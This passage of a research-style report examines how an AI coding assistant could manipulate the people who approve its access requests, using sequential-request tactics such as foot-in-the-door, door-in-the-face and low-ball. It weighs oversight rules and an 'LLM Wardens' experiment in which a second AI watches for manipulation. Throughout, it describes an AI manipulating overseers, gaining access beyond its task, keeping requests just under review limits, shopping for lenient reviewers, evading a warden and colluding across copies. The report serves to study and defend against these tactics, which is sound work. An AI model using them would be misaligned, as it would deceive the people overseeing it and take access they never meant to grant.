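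In the hopeful case, a wary reviewer remembers the earlier steps and may recognise the plan by the sixth or seventh and start refusing. Even then, the plan passes twice as often as it would have as a single request. Repeating refused steps nearly guarantees success if each answer is independent, but barely helps if reviewers stick to their answers, as the students in the museum experiment did.

If 90 per cent of reviewers approve each step, then between 20 and 90 per cent approve every step, however their answers are related. The figure is 90 per cent if the same reviewers refuse every step and the rest approve everything, and 20 per cent if no reviewer refuses more than one step.

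Data from Claude Code allow a loose comparison between approving whole plans and approving single steps. Users reject 39 per cent of plans and 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people look harder at plans, but users could also reject plans more often because each plan covers several actions. If they rejected each action independently 3 per cent of the time, they would reject a sixteen-action plan about 39 per cent of the time (1 − 0.97¹⁶). They may also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to danger, such as wanting the program built differently. To learn whether approvers notice more in a whole plan, researchers would have to show the same dangerous plan to some of them in one piece and to others step by step.

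## Which rules for handling requests would limit the tactics?

No single rule would limit every tactic, but some combinations come close. The most promising combination sets a limit on total access before the work starts and has someone who took no part in the earlier exchange decide on any request beyond that limit. The evidence comes from studies of inspectors, auditors and people who received requests from strangers. None of them tested a rule on requests from an AI, so applying the results to an AI's overseers is an inference.

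### Limits written in advance

Before a coding assistant starts work, someone can write down which folders it may read, which files it may change and how long that access lasts. An evaluator can fix the pass mark and the number of hints allowed before a test. Similarly, employers using structured interviews settle the questions and the scoring before they meet any candidate.

A limit written before reading the request gives the approver a standard that doesn't come from the assistant. In the bargaining research by Petrowsky and colleagues, ambitious first offers drew higher counteroffers. If an approver writes down "five hours" before reading a request for 40, the request at least can't have influenced that choice. None of the experiments on foot-in-the-door, door-in-the-face or the low-ball tested whether writing a limit first protects people, so the case for this rule rests mostly on reasoning.

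A written limit does little if the people who apply it have a reason to ignore it. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to meet pollution limits and submit a yearly audit. Under the usual system, auditors reported 93 per cent of plants as within the limit for suspended particles, a form of air pollution. Independent engineers took readings at the same plants and found 59 per cent over the limit.

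The auditors' false readings also clustered just below the limit. They placed 73 per cent of plants between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where the engineers found only 19 per cent. A reading just inside the limit passes without attracting attention. An assistant that knows the limits on its requests could keep just inside them too. An organisation that sends any request for ten or more folders to a second reviewer should therefore look out for a run of requests for nine.

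Limits are also hard to set well. Limits that are too tight force the approver to keep granting exceptions, which brings back case-by-case judgment, while limits that are too loose give the assistant access the task doesn't need. In a test, the evaluator also has to consider how exceptions could bias the result. If a model can ask for a second look only at answers marked wrong, corrections can only raise its score. The fair rule is to recheck a random sample of all the answers.

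### A running total

A limit stops only the kinds of accumulation that its author foresaw. A running total catches more, because the reviewer sees everything the assistant already has alongside each new request and can judge the whole. In the eight-step example, a reviewer would approve the whole plan 5 per cent of the time, but the plan got through 43 per cent of the time when it was split into steps. If the running total led the reviewer to judge the eighth step as if it were the whole plan, at most about 5 per cent of such plans would pass.

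The total might also strengthen foot-in-the-door. Dolinski suggested that people consider an earlier yes only when a harder request makes them think back to it, and a list of past approvals would jog their memory. Suppose the list doubled the odds of approving the last step, which is roughly the foot-in-the-door effect under the best conditions:

- odds without the reminder: 0.05/0.95 ≈ 0.053
- odds with it: 0.105, and 0.105/1.105 ≈ 9.5 per cent

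Even then, far fewer plans would pass than the 43 per cent that pass in pieces.

A poor list would be a bigger problem. An approver can't tell from ten folder names that one folder holds passwords and another holds the program that uses them. The list needs to include a description of what the assistant could do with all of its permissions together, preferably written by someone other than the assistant. The approver should also compare the total with the original limit rather than with yesterday's total. An eleventh folder adds 10 per cent to ten folders, but a fifty-first adds only 2 per cent to fifty, so each addition looks smaller than the last.

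The approver may also judge a total poorly after helping to build it up, like the auditors in Hatfield, Mullis and Trotman's study who felt partly to blame for accumulated errors.

### Approvals that lapse

If an approver has allowed an hour's work with every change reviewed, that permission should end when the assistant needs a second hour or wants to skip the reviews. This rule prevents an assistant from stretching an approved job without asking. It doesn't by itself prevent the low-ball, because the approver still remembers having agreed the first time. The people in the low-ball experiments also got a second decision. Cialdini's students could back out when they heard about the seven o'clock start, and more than half accepted it anyway.

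The rule works better if someone else decides on the new terms. In Burger and Petty's experiment, the low-ball lost its effect when a different experimenter made the second request. A new approver should feel even freer to refuse because they haven't agreed to anything.

Organisations will want to exempt trivial changes, and that exemption is probably where the rule would fail. Burger and Caputo concluded that the low-ball seems to work best when the second request is only slightly more demanding than the first, so exempting small changes would let through those that suit the tactic. Suppose the organisation lets each extension add 10 per cent to the last approved version. Ten extensions would multiply the original permission by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. If the organisation instead measures the 10 per cent from the original terms, the permission can never grow by more than a tenth in total.

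Burger and Caputo's other condition for a strong low-ball effect is that people state their agreement publicly, so an approver could also read a proposal, ask about the duration and the checks, and give no sign of agreement until the terms are final. This takes almost no effort, but it can't help if the assistant revises the terms after the approver has agreed.

The main drawback of lapsing approvals is that they penalise honest revisions. If every revision means half a day's wait, users will learn to have the assistant ask for more than it needs at the start, and a model trained to finish tasks quickly might learn to do the same. That would undo the benefit of asking for as little access as possible. Reviewers therefore have to decide on revised requests quickly, even if they judge them strictly.

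### Waiting

A delay of several days weakens door-in-the-face but doesn't seem to weaken foot-in-the-door. Cann, Sherman and Elkes tested both tactics in one experiment. Some people first agreed to a small request and others refused a large one. Everyone then heard the same moderate request, either immediately or seven to ten days later. Agreeing to the small request made people more likely to comply at both times, but refusing the large one did so only when the moderate request followed immediately.

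The pooled results are similar. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* found that door-in-the-face worked only when the delay between requests was brief, while the length of the delay made no difference to foot-in-the-door. Feeley, Anker and Aloe found in 2012 that when more than a day passed after the refusal, compliance no longer exceeded the control group's. However, delay had no statistically significant influence on the size of the effect in their analysis, so the evidence for a one-day threshold is weaker than that finding suggests.

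A delay could even help an assistant that uses the foot-in-the-door tactic. *When Manipulation Backfires* (Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger, 1999) reports an experiment in which people who had agreed to a small request then heard a larger one, from the same person or a different one, either immediately or two days later. They complied less often than a control group when the same person asked again immediately, but more often in the other three conditions.

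An approver who gets two requests from the same assistant within a minute is in the situation where the foot-in-the-door tactic backfired, and a compulsory two-day wait would put them in the one where it worked. But the tactic doesn't reliably backfire when there is no delay. Cann and colleagues found the usual effect without one, and the same-session experiments that Ferguson and colleagues pooled also showed it on average.

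An organisation can avoid most of this problem by requiring a wait only when the assistant returns with a reduced request after a refusal. Even then the benefit is modest, because the *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* found a small average effect. Most reduced requests are probably honest attempts to meet the approver's objection, and delaying each by a day would hold up a lot of legitimate work. The rule therefore makes sense almost exclusively for permissions that could do serious harm.

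These experiments compared immediate requests with requests made days later, so it is unclear whether an hour would be enough. The effect of a delay on the low-ball is also uncertain. Masli and Terveen waited six days before changing the terms and found no reliable benefit from the tactic, but they also asked for at least fifteen times as much work, which could explain the result equally well.

### A decision without the bargaining

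A reviewer who sees the final request but not the exchange that led to it is in the same position as the direct-request control group in an experiment. A rule requiring such a reviewer therefore removes the sequence effect by definition, whether the effect comes from self-perception, guilt, contrast or a cause psychologists haven't thought of.

In practice, the final request may still refer to the earlier bargaining. If the assistant writes that it now needs "only" the project and no longer the whole server, it brings back the comparison with the larger request. The harm may be limited, because in the first zoo experiment merely hearing about the larger request seems to have had much less effect than refusing it.

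Accumulation is a more serious weakness. A reviewer who sees only the request for a tenth folder will judge it as a request for one folder. The reviewer should therefore see every permission now in force, and not the demands that failed. But a failed demand is sometimes useful evidence. If the first approver refused because the assistant wanted passwords that had nothing to do with its task, the next reviewer ought to know, even though this reveals part of the bargaining.

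Half-changed files would still give the new reviewer a reason to let the job continue. An organisation can reduce that pressure by having the assistant work on a copy of the program, so that stopping the job leaves the original in working order.

### Changing the reviewer

Replacing the reviewer at intervals is a weaker version of the same idea. The new reviewer hasn't agreed to anything yet, but can read the record and will soon have their own history with the assistant.

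The largest body of field evidence on this comes from factory audits. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits that checked whether almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries met labour standards set by their multinational customers. Audit teams that included someone who had audited the factory before reported 4 per cent fewer violations, about 6.2 instead of the average 6.5.

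A factory might simply have improved by the time an auditor came back. Short and colleagues dealt with this by comparing each factory with itself and adjusting for how many audits it had already undergone. The auditing firm also told them that it assigned auditors according to language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, which makes it less likely that returning auditors got the easier visits. But the researchers had no independent count of the violations, so some of the difference could come from newcomers citing trivial faults that a returning auditor would sensibly overlook.

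The 4 per cent gain, if real, is small, and rotating in less-trained auditors could cancel it. Each additional training course taken by a team's best-trained member was associated with about 0.14 more reported violations. Replacing a returning auditor with a new one adds about 0.3 reported violations, so the gain disappears if the new team's best-trained member has taken two fewer courses. Several managers of auditing firms also said that a returning auditor can finish sooner, which makes the audit cheaper.

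Rotating reviewers on a monthly schedule is also too slow for these tactics. A coding assistant can make dozens of requests in an afternoon, and the same reviewer will hear all of them. Bringing in a new reviewer when a request passes a limit would be better.

### Who chooses the reviewer?

Who pays the auditor seems to matter more than whether the auditor is new. In the factory audits, teams reported 8 per cent fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid for the audit than when the customer did. The Gujarat experiment gives stronger evidence because the researchers assigned plants to the new system at random and checked the auditors' reports against independent readings.

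Under the old system in Gujarat, plants chose and paid their own auditors. The regulations required a standard report format and barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, but auditors still falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limits.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants over two years. They made four changes:

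- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year. Other plants paid about 24,000, which was probably less than a proper audit cost.
- They sent engineers, unannounced, to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings.
- In the second year, they paid the more accurate auditors more.

| Measure | Usual system | New system |
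|---|---|---|
| Particle readings just inside the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just inside the limit, according to engineers | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings of all kinds that auditors reported as within the limits | 29 in 100 | about 5 in 100 |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from recruiting more honest auditors. The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

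Because the changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show what random assignment would have achieved alone. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depended on one another. A plant could still have secretly paid an auditor without the repeat readings, and auditors would still have gained business from a reputation for leniency without random assignment.

These auditors falsified reports because it paid, not because a plant manager had used a concession tactic on them. The result is still relevant to AI, because the user who approves a coding assistant's requests often wants the project finished, and a team that picks its own reviewer can pick a lenient one. An organisation could draw the second reviewer at random from people outside the project, and have a third person review a random fifth of the approvals. If someone approved ten bad requests, there would be an 89 per cent chance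 that at least one was reviewed again (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

### When is it the same requester?

Most of the experiments changed the requester, which is different from changing the reviewer. In Snyder and Cunningham's *To comply or not comply* (1975), one organisation made the first request and another then asked people to answer 30 questions. Of those who had heard a small request first, 51.9 per cent agreed, compared with 33.3 per cent of a control group and 21.9 per cent of those who had heard a large request first. Foot-in-the-door still worked when the requester changed, but door-in-the-face seems to have reduced agreement.

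It is hard to say when the requester has changed if the requester is an AI. A company may run fifty copies of one model on different tasks, and a single task may pass from one copy to another. The approver might see the copies as one requester because they share a name and manner, or as fifty because each opens a new conversation. The sense of obligation that makes door-in-the-face and the low-ball more effective presumably depends on which view the approver takes. None of the experiments tested this.

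Giving each copy its own name might therefore weaken those two tactics. It would do little about foot-in-the-door and could make accumulation worse, since ten copies could each get one folder and pool what they found. Copies that work on the same task or can share files should count as one requester in the running total, even if the approver gives them different names.

Refusals need the same treatment. If a second copy can take a refused request to another reviewer, the assistant can shop for a lenient one, as plants in Gujarat could shop for an auditor. If each reviewer independently has a 30 per cent chance of approving a request, the chance that at least one of three approves it is 66 per cent (1 − 0.7³). A repeated request should include the earlier refusal and the reason for it. The refusal shouldn't automatically block the new request, because a copy with a different task may have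 a good reason to need the same folder.

### A fixed form

The way someone asks can matter as much as the order of the requests. In Maj's bookshop experiment, the low-ball worked only when the seller apologised, and in Terrier and colleagues' experiment, one reproachful sentence made door-in-the-face much more effective. A form that asks only what access the assistant wants, why, for how long and with what checks leaves little room for apologies or reproaches. It also shows the approver all the terms at once, which makes it harder to add a sweetener halfway through, as the that's-not-all tactic does.

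There is some evidence that prompts help the person doing the checking. Florida gave its restaurant inspectors a handheld device that reminded them of 1,000 possible violations. Jin and Lee (2013), in *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance*, found that inspectors detected 11 per cent more violations as a result. This supports giving an approver a list of things to look for. It is weaker evidence for a form that the requester fills in, and such forms did not stop Gujarat's auditors from entering false readings.

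Unusual requests rarely fit a form. A free-text box would let the assistant explain them, but it would also let the assistant try to persuade the approver again. An organisation could restrict the box to things the approver can verify, such as an error message or the line of code that needs the new folder. An approver who sees a hundred identical forms a day may stop reading them, so it makes sense to require the full form only for requests that go beyond the limits.

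### Seven rules compared

In the table, "yes" means that a rule should remove most of the problem. Only the entries for delay under foot-in-the-door and door-in-the-face come from experiments that varied the delay. The entries for a decision without the bargaining follow from the definition of a control group, and the rest are inferences.

| Rule | Foot-in-the-door | Door-in-the-face | Low-ball | Accumulation |
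|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits written in advance | Partly | Partly | Partly | Only if the limit covers the total |
| Running total | No, and may remind the approver of an earlier yes | No | Partly: shows how far the terms have moved | Yes |
| Approval lapses when terms change | No | No | Partly: the same approver may still feel bound | Partly: old permissions expire |
| Decision without the bargaining | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless work is half done | No |
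| Delay of several days | No, and may help the tactic | Yes | Unknown | No |
| Change of reviewer | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | No, and may hide it |
| Fixed form | Little | Partly: no reproaches | Partly: no apologies | Only if it lists earlier permissions |

Two of these rules work best together, because judging a request apart from the bargaining that led to it counters the sequence effect but doesn't prevent accumulation, which a running total of concessions would catch. Applying both to every request would be slow, so an organisation also needs a limit, written in advance, that determines which requests get both.

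### The folder again

Suppose a coding assistant has to repair a program. Before it starts, someone outside the project sets a written limit on its access. The assistant may read five named folders and change files in two of them, working on a copy of the program for up to four hours. It may not open the folder of passwords. The assistant asks for the first folder, then the second, and the user working with it approves each request in seconds. Because the limit covers the total, these small approvals can't add up to more access than the person who set it intended.

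The assistant then asks for full control of the server, and the user refuses. A minute later, it asks to change files throughout the project. This exceeds the limit, so the request goes to a randomly chosen reviewer, who sees the five folders, the new request and the error message that prompted it. The reviewer doesn't see the request for the server, so it can't make the new one look modest. If the assistant later needs a fifth hour, or wants to work on the original program instead of the copy, the approval lapses and a different reviewer decides.

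The reviewer may not understand why the repair needs so many files. The user has watched the assistant trace the fault for two hours and may know perfectly well that the request is justified. Some invented figures show what is at stake. Suppose 100 requests go beyond the limit, and 90 of them are justified:

| Who decides | Justified requests refused (of 90) | Unjustified requests approved (of 10) |
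|---|---|---|
| The user who knows the project | 5 | 8 |
| A fresh reviewer | 17 | 4 |

The fresh reviewer prevents four bad approvals but adds twelve mistaken refusals. That is worthwhile only if a bad approval does more than three times as much harm as a mistaken refusal. It almost certainly does when the folder contains passwords, but probably doesn't when the folder contains old test results, in which case the user should decide.

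The reviewer can reduce the mistaken refusals by asking the user, instead of the assistant, what the repair needs. The user has heard all of the assistant's requests and may have been swayed by them, so the reviewer should ask for facts about the fault rather than a recommendation.

Reviewing requests also takes time. If the assistant makes 40 requests in a day and a fresh reviewer needs ten minutes for each, reviewing them all takes almost seven hours. If 36 of them fall within the limit, reviewing the other four takes 40 minutes. A slightly too generous limit may therefore protect the project better than a strict one, because reviewers with only four requests to consider have time to read them.

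## Do warnings, training or a second AI protect the overseer?

A second AI that reads the conversation and privately warns the user looks more promising than training, though researchers have tested it on people in only one experiment. In large field trials, teaching employees to spot deceptive emails barely changed how often they fell for them. People who recognise a concession tactic trust the persuader less, but they may recognise it too late to change how they respond to the current request. The evidence on recognition and training comes from people dealing with other people. The experiment with a second AI provides direct evidence about AI persuasion, but its participants were paid research subjects rather than working overseers.

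### Recognising a tactic

According to Jordan, the idea that people recognise influence attempts and cope with them comes from Friestad and Wright, who published it in 1994. A customer who knows that car dealers often pretend to discover a mistake in the price will take the news as a sales tactic rather than bad luck. Recognising a tactic should help most when it depends on a sense of obligation, since nobody owes a favour in return for a concession they believe was staged. It may help less against perceptual contrast. Incremental concession tactics are also hard to recognise while they are happening, because each request can look innocent on its own.

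Wong and Howard (2018), in *Think twice before using door-in-the-face tactics in repeated negotiation*, studied what happens when people do notice the tactic. They ran two negotiation experiments, one with students in Hong Kong and one with experienced professionals in the UK. The Program on Negotiation's *The Door in the Face Technique* describes the first, in which 180 students played buyers and sellers. The researchers taught the buyers the tactic and told some of them to use it when bargaining over a display screen. Afterwards they taught some of the sellers about negotiation tactics and asked whether the buyer had used any. The same pairs then bargained over a microchip.

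Sellers who had detected the tactic made more demanding opening offers in the second negotiation and got better deals. They also found the buyer less trustworthy and were more likely to choose someone else for a joint project. The professionals in the second experiment also trusted the other side less and switched partners more often.

However, the sellers in the first experiment learned about the tactic only after closing the first deal. The experiment therefore shows that people distrust a persuader they have caught, but it does not show whether knowing the tactic beforehand would have helped them resist it. Sellers who noticed the tactic may also have been more suspicious to begin with, which would explain part of the difference.

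Later distrust is still of some use to an approver, who will hear from the same assistant again within minutes. But the sellers could act on their distrust by demanding a better price or finding another partner, whereas an approver can usually only refuse, and may have no other assistant to turn to.

### Suspecting an honest requester

A buyer who opens low and then raises the offer may be using door-in-the-face or just bargaining, and a seller who can't tell which will punish both. Similarly, an assistant that asks for less after a refusal is often doing what the approver wanted, so training approvers to distrust every reduced request would discourage reasonable behaviour.

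Suspicion can lead people to turn down good offers even when nobody has used a tactic. *Cynicism in negotiation* discusses buyers who become sceptical of sellers just because sellers want to sell. Richardson's *Overcome Buyer Cynicism*, a blog post for salespeople, describes an experiment in which buyers would have been better off buying some cards, but most declined when a human seller was present. They were more willing to buy from a computer. If approvers react the same way, they may be less guarded with software than with a colleague, though an assistant that argues for its request could make them suspicious, as a salesperson does.

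### Training people to spot deception

Nobody seems to have run a large trial of training against concession tactics, but several large trials have tested training against phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive email to get someone to click a link or give up a password. Phishing usually involves one request rather than a series, but the trials are relevant because they measure whether training helps busy people notice a bad request among many ordinary ones, as an approver must.

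One of the best studies of phishing training is *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues. In 2023, a hospital system in San Diego randomly assigned its 19,789 employees to five groups and sent them a fake phishing email each month for eight months. Employees who clicked the link saw a training page in four of the groups and only an error message in the fifth, the control group.

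Averaged across the hospital's ten emails, about 13.8 per cent of the control group clicked, compared with 12.0 per cent of the trained groups. The odds ratio was 0.905 after adjusting for other differences. The choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2 per cent of recipients clicked on a fake password notice, but 31 per cent clicked on a supposed change to the vacation policy.

Training that weak would do little to protect approvers. About 86 per cent of testers approved the dangerous command planted in Anthropic's test. An odds ratio of 0.905 would lower that to 85 per cent.

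The effect was small partly because people didn't read the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 per cent of them. Those who finished an interactive exercise had 19 per cent lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who left theirs unfinished. The exercise might have helped them, or people who finish such exercises might be more careful anyway.

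The hospital also required a longer, annual security course. Employees who had taken it in the past month clicked about as often as those who hadn't for over a year. The hospital didn't randomise when employees took the course, but Ho and colleagues found no link between how recently they took it and whether they clicked, after adjusting for the email, the month and each person's earlier failures.

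In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) randomly assigned employees at a financial technology company to a video course, the same course with interactive exercises, or no training. Among the 12,511 who completed the study, 10.5 per cent of those trained beforehand clicked on a fake email, compared with 9.8 per cent of the untrained.

The title overstates this result, because only 462 people were in the untrained group. By a rough calculation, the true effect of training could be anything from a drop of two percentage points in the click rate to a rise of three and a half, a range that includes the small benefit at the hospital. Training also seemed to help more with the most convincing emails than with the obvious ones, but at most about 170 untrained people received a convincing one, so this needs another test.

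Some programmes report much better results. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports that the share of employees fooled by a fake email fell from 8.5 per cent in January to an average of 4.2 per cent in the last quarter. But this drop alone doesn't show that training worked. At the hospital, the choice of email alone could change the click rate by nearly 30 percentage points, so emails that were slightly easier to spot in the last quarter would be enough to halve the rate.

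### How long training lasts

In *An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time*, Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues (2020) followed a training programme in a German public office with 409 employees. They asked people to sort phishing emails from genuine ones, which is easier than noticing one during a working day. People did better immediately after the training and remained better than before it four months later, but after six months the improvement was no longer detectable. Reminders using videos or interactive examples then helped for at least another six months. Ho and colleagues cite other research in which the benefit disappeared within a month.

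Reminders may matter more than the content of training. According to Ho and colleagues' summary of *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), trained employees did slightly better afterwards, but no better than employees who had received only an email warning them of consequences if they failed again. This suggests that a brief reminder before a risky decision could help approvers as much as an afternoon's course, in far less time. If reminders appeared too often, approvers would presumably start clicking through them.

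Training can also coincide with worse behaviour. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed 17 fake phishing campaigns sent to 19,341 university employees. People who clicked on one email, and so saw the training page, clicked on the next one 20 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for people who hadn't clicked. Much of that gap exists because some people are always more likely to click. After adjusting for this, Hydari and colleagues estimated that clicking and seeing the page raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

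This doesn't contradict the hospital trial. Hydari and colleagues compared people who had clicked with people who hadn't, while the hospital trial compared clickers who saw a training page with clickers who saw an error message. Clicking may make people more likely to click again, and a training page may undo a little of that.

The increase was larger when the next email used similar persuasive cues, which looks somewhat like a sequence effect, although the emails didn't form a series of requests. Hydari and colleagues suggest another reason, that a mistake without consequences emboldens people. Pages that explained the emotions and mental shortcuts a scammer exploits, or urged people to report suspicious emails, largely removed the increase, while pages that showed the email with its warning signs marked made it slightly larger.

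An organisation could run the same kind of exercise on its approvers by occasionally sending them a harmless fake request that they should refuse. This evidence suggests that the exercise would be more useful for measuring their attention than for improving it.

Reporting could also protect people who don't notice the deception. Rozema and Davis found that nine of the 17 fake emails that drew both reports and clicks were reported before anyone clicked. An approver who spots a suspicious series of requests could similarly warn colleagues who oversee other copies of the same assistant. The warning would have to reach them quickly, since the median report arrived after 21 minutes and an assistant acts on an approval at once.

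### The warden experiment

People who receive training have to remember the lesson months later. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tried giving people help during the conversation. A second AI, which they call a warden, reads each message and sends the user a private note if it suspects manipulation. It can't see the first AI's private reasoning or block its messages, and the user makes the decision.

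The researchers recruited 120 people online. Each discussed four decisions with an AI, which had a hidden goal in two of the conversations and was honest in the other two. Some people had a warden throughout and others had none. The manipulating AI was Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The manipulating AI got the decision it wanted 65.4 per cent of the time without a warden and 30.4 per cent of the time with one. Some people would have made the bad choice without any persuasion, so 65.4 per cent overstates the share of people the AI persuaded. The 35-point drop is a fairer measure of the warden's effect.

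| Decision | What the manipulating AI wanted | Drop in its success with a warden | What the warden did to honest conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| File access | Access to the user's whole home folder | 39 points | Made users less willing to share a folder, though they typically offered something narrower |
| Investment | A fund with a high broker's fee | 45 points | Made some users too concerned with the worst case |
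| Board pitch | A bold plan that would probably pay less | 38 points | Led more users to the better plan |
| Hiring | The weaker candidate | 19 points | Mistook discussion of the candidates' trade-offs for steering |

The drop in hiring could be due to chance. If the researchers divided people evenly, each figure in the third column comes from comparing about 30 conversations with a warden to about 30 without, so its margin of error is more than 20 points either way. So the table is good evidence that the warden helped with file access, but not good evidence that it helped less there than with investment.

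In the file-access conversations, people were setting up a website with a coding assistant. The manipulating assistant tried to get permission to read and change everything in the user's home folder, which holds personal files. In one case the warden pointed out that a website project didn't need such broad access. It sometimes objected to honest assistants too, including one trying to read the website's own folder for a picture and a short biography.

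Users who became wary of an honest assistant typically offered to upload particular files or paste in the text it needed, rather than refusing outright. The researchers counted this as a loss for the honest assistant, but it was partly a gain in security, because the work could still go ahead with less access than the assistant had asked for. Sharing files this way would be more of a nuisance in a repair that needed forty of them.

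This part of the experiment resembles the foot-in-the-door technique, because the assistant asked a series of yes-or-no questions leading up to a final request involving the home folder. But no group heard only the final request, so the experiment can't show whether the earlier questions helped the assistant or whether the warden countered their effect. The simulations described below didn't make that comparison either.

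This warden may well miss a gradual foot-in-the-door sequence. The researchers told it to speak up about false urgency, guilt or mounting pressure, and to stay silent when a request seemed routine. In a well-made sequence, every request seems routine. The warden objected to the home folder request because of how much access the assistant requested, not because of how it had led up to the request. A warden would probably need the written limit and a running total of permissions to catch the sequence as well.

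With a 30.4 per cent success rate, an AI that can start again after each failure could also succeed through persistence, just as it could by taking a refused request from one reviewer to the next. But users would probably grow warier after the first attempt.

### The price of false alarms

With a warden present, honest assistants got the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often. The experiment was too small to measure this loss precisely, and the true figure could be anywhere from close to zero to nearly 20 points.

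Whether the loss is acceptable depends on how common manipulation is. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 conversations involve a manipulating AI, and that the warden performs as it did in the experiment:

- bad decisions prevented: 10 × 0.35 = 3.5
- good decisions lost: 990 × 0.086 ≈ 85

The warden would then spoil about 24 good decisions for every bad one it prevented. The numbers would be equal only if about one in five conversations were manipulative. Like a fresh reviewer, the warden is worth using only for requests that could do serious harm, though the loss would be smaller if most of the spoiled decisions turned out to be offers of narrower access.

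### Weaker advisers

Overseers may have to supervise AI systems more capable than any adviser they trust. Wachowiak and colleagues therefore ran 16,212 simulated conversations about 14 decisions, with language models playing the users. In one comparison, the manipulator was the strongest of three models from the same developer and the user was the weakest. The manipulator's success depended on the warden:

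- no warden: 34.7 per cent
- a warden no stronger than the simulated user: 13.5 per cent
- a warden of middling strength: 12.8 per cent
- a warden as strong as the manipulator: 10.8 per cent

Having any warden mattered much more than having a strong one. Spotting a manipulative message may simply be easier than writing one that works.

These figures are weaker evidence about how people behave, because the simulated users followed the warden's advice much more closely than the human participants did. Wachowiak and colleagues recommend the simulations for comparing warden designs, not for predicting human behaviour. The loss for honest assistants was also larger, at 14.8 points.

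In the simulations, the manipulator succeeded 23 points less often when the warden could explain its concern than when it could send only a fixed notice that the conversation was risky. Telling the simulated users to be sceptical, without a warden, worked fairly well, but several of the wardens did better. If people respond similarly, which the researchers haven't tested, a note such as "this project doesn't need your home folder" should help an approver more than a red "high risk" label.

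### Is the adviser open to the same tactics?

An AI adviser doesn't get tired, but a sequence of requests might still influence it. Jordan found in 2026 that some models were more likely to comply with a request after refusing a larger one, and others were less likely. An organisation therefore can't assume that its adviser is immune or that it has the same weaknesses as a person, and would have to test the model it uses.

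The result applies most directly to an AI that grants or refuses requests itself, as the automated check in Claude Code does. A warden doesn't grant requests, so a sequence of them could affect it only by changing what it reports. If it has let ten small requests pass without reporting them, it might treat the eleventh as normal. Nobody has measured whether this happens.

Wachowiak and colleagues also tested their wardens against a fairly easy opponent. The manipulating AI apparently had no information about the warden and did not try to evade it. An AI that expected a warden could avoid appeals to guilt or urgency and keep each request small, relying on the tactics the warden is least likely to notice.

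If the same model serves as both assistant and adviser, the adviser might also miss or excuse what the assistant is doing. The strongest wardens in the simulations reduced manipulation the most, even though they were the same models as the manipulators they watched. But the researchers had instructed one copy to manipulate and the other to look for manipulation. Two copies that shared a goal of their own might oppose each other less readily.

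Like the assistant, the adviser persuades the overseer. The experiment's participants rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5, and its notes changed many of their decisions. A mistaken or compromised adviser would have the same influence, and in the investment task the warden led some people away from good advice. An approver should therefore be able to check an adviser's reasons just as they would an assistant's, for example by looking at which files the task uses.

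An AI adviser has one advantage over a human reviewer in that the organisation can choose what it remembers. One copy could read the whole conversation and look for escalation, while another, like the fresh reviewer, could see only the current request and the permissions already in force. If the two copies disagreed, the request could go to a person. This would be easy to try, but no experiment has yet tested whether it works.
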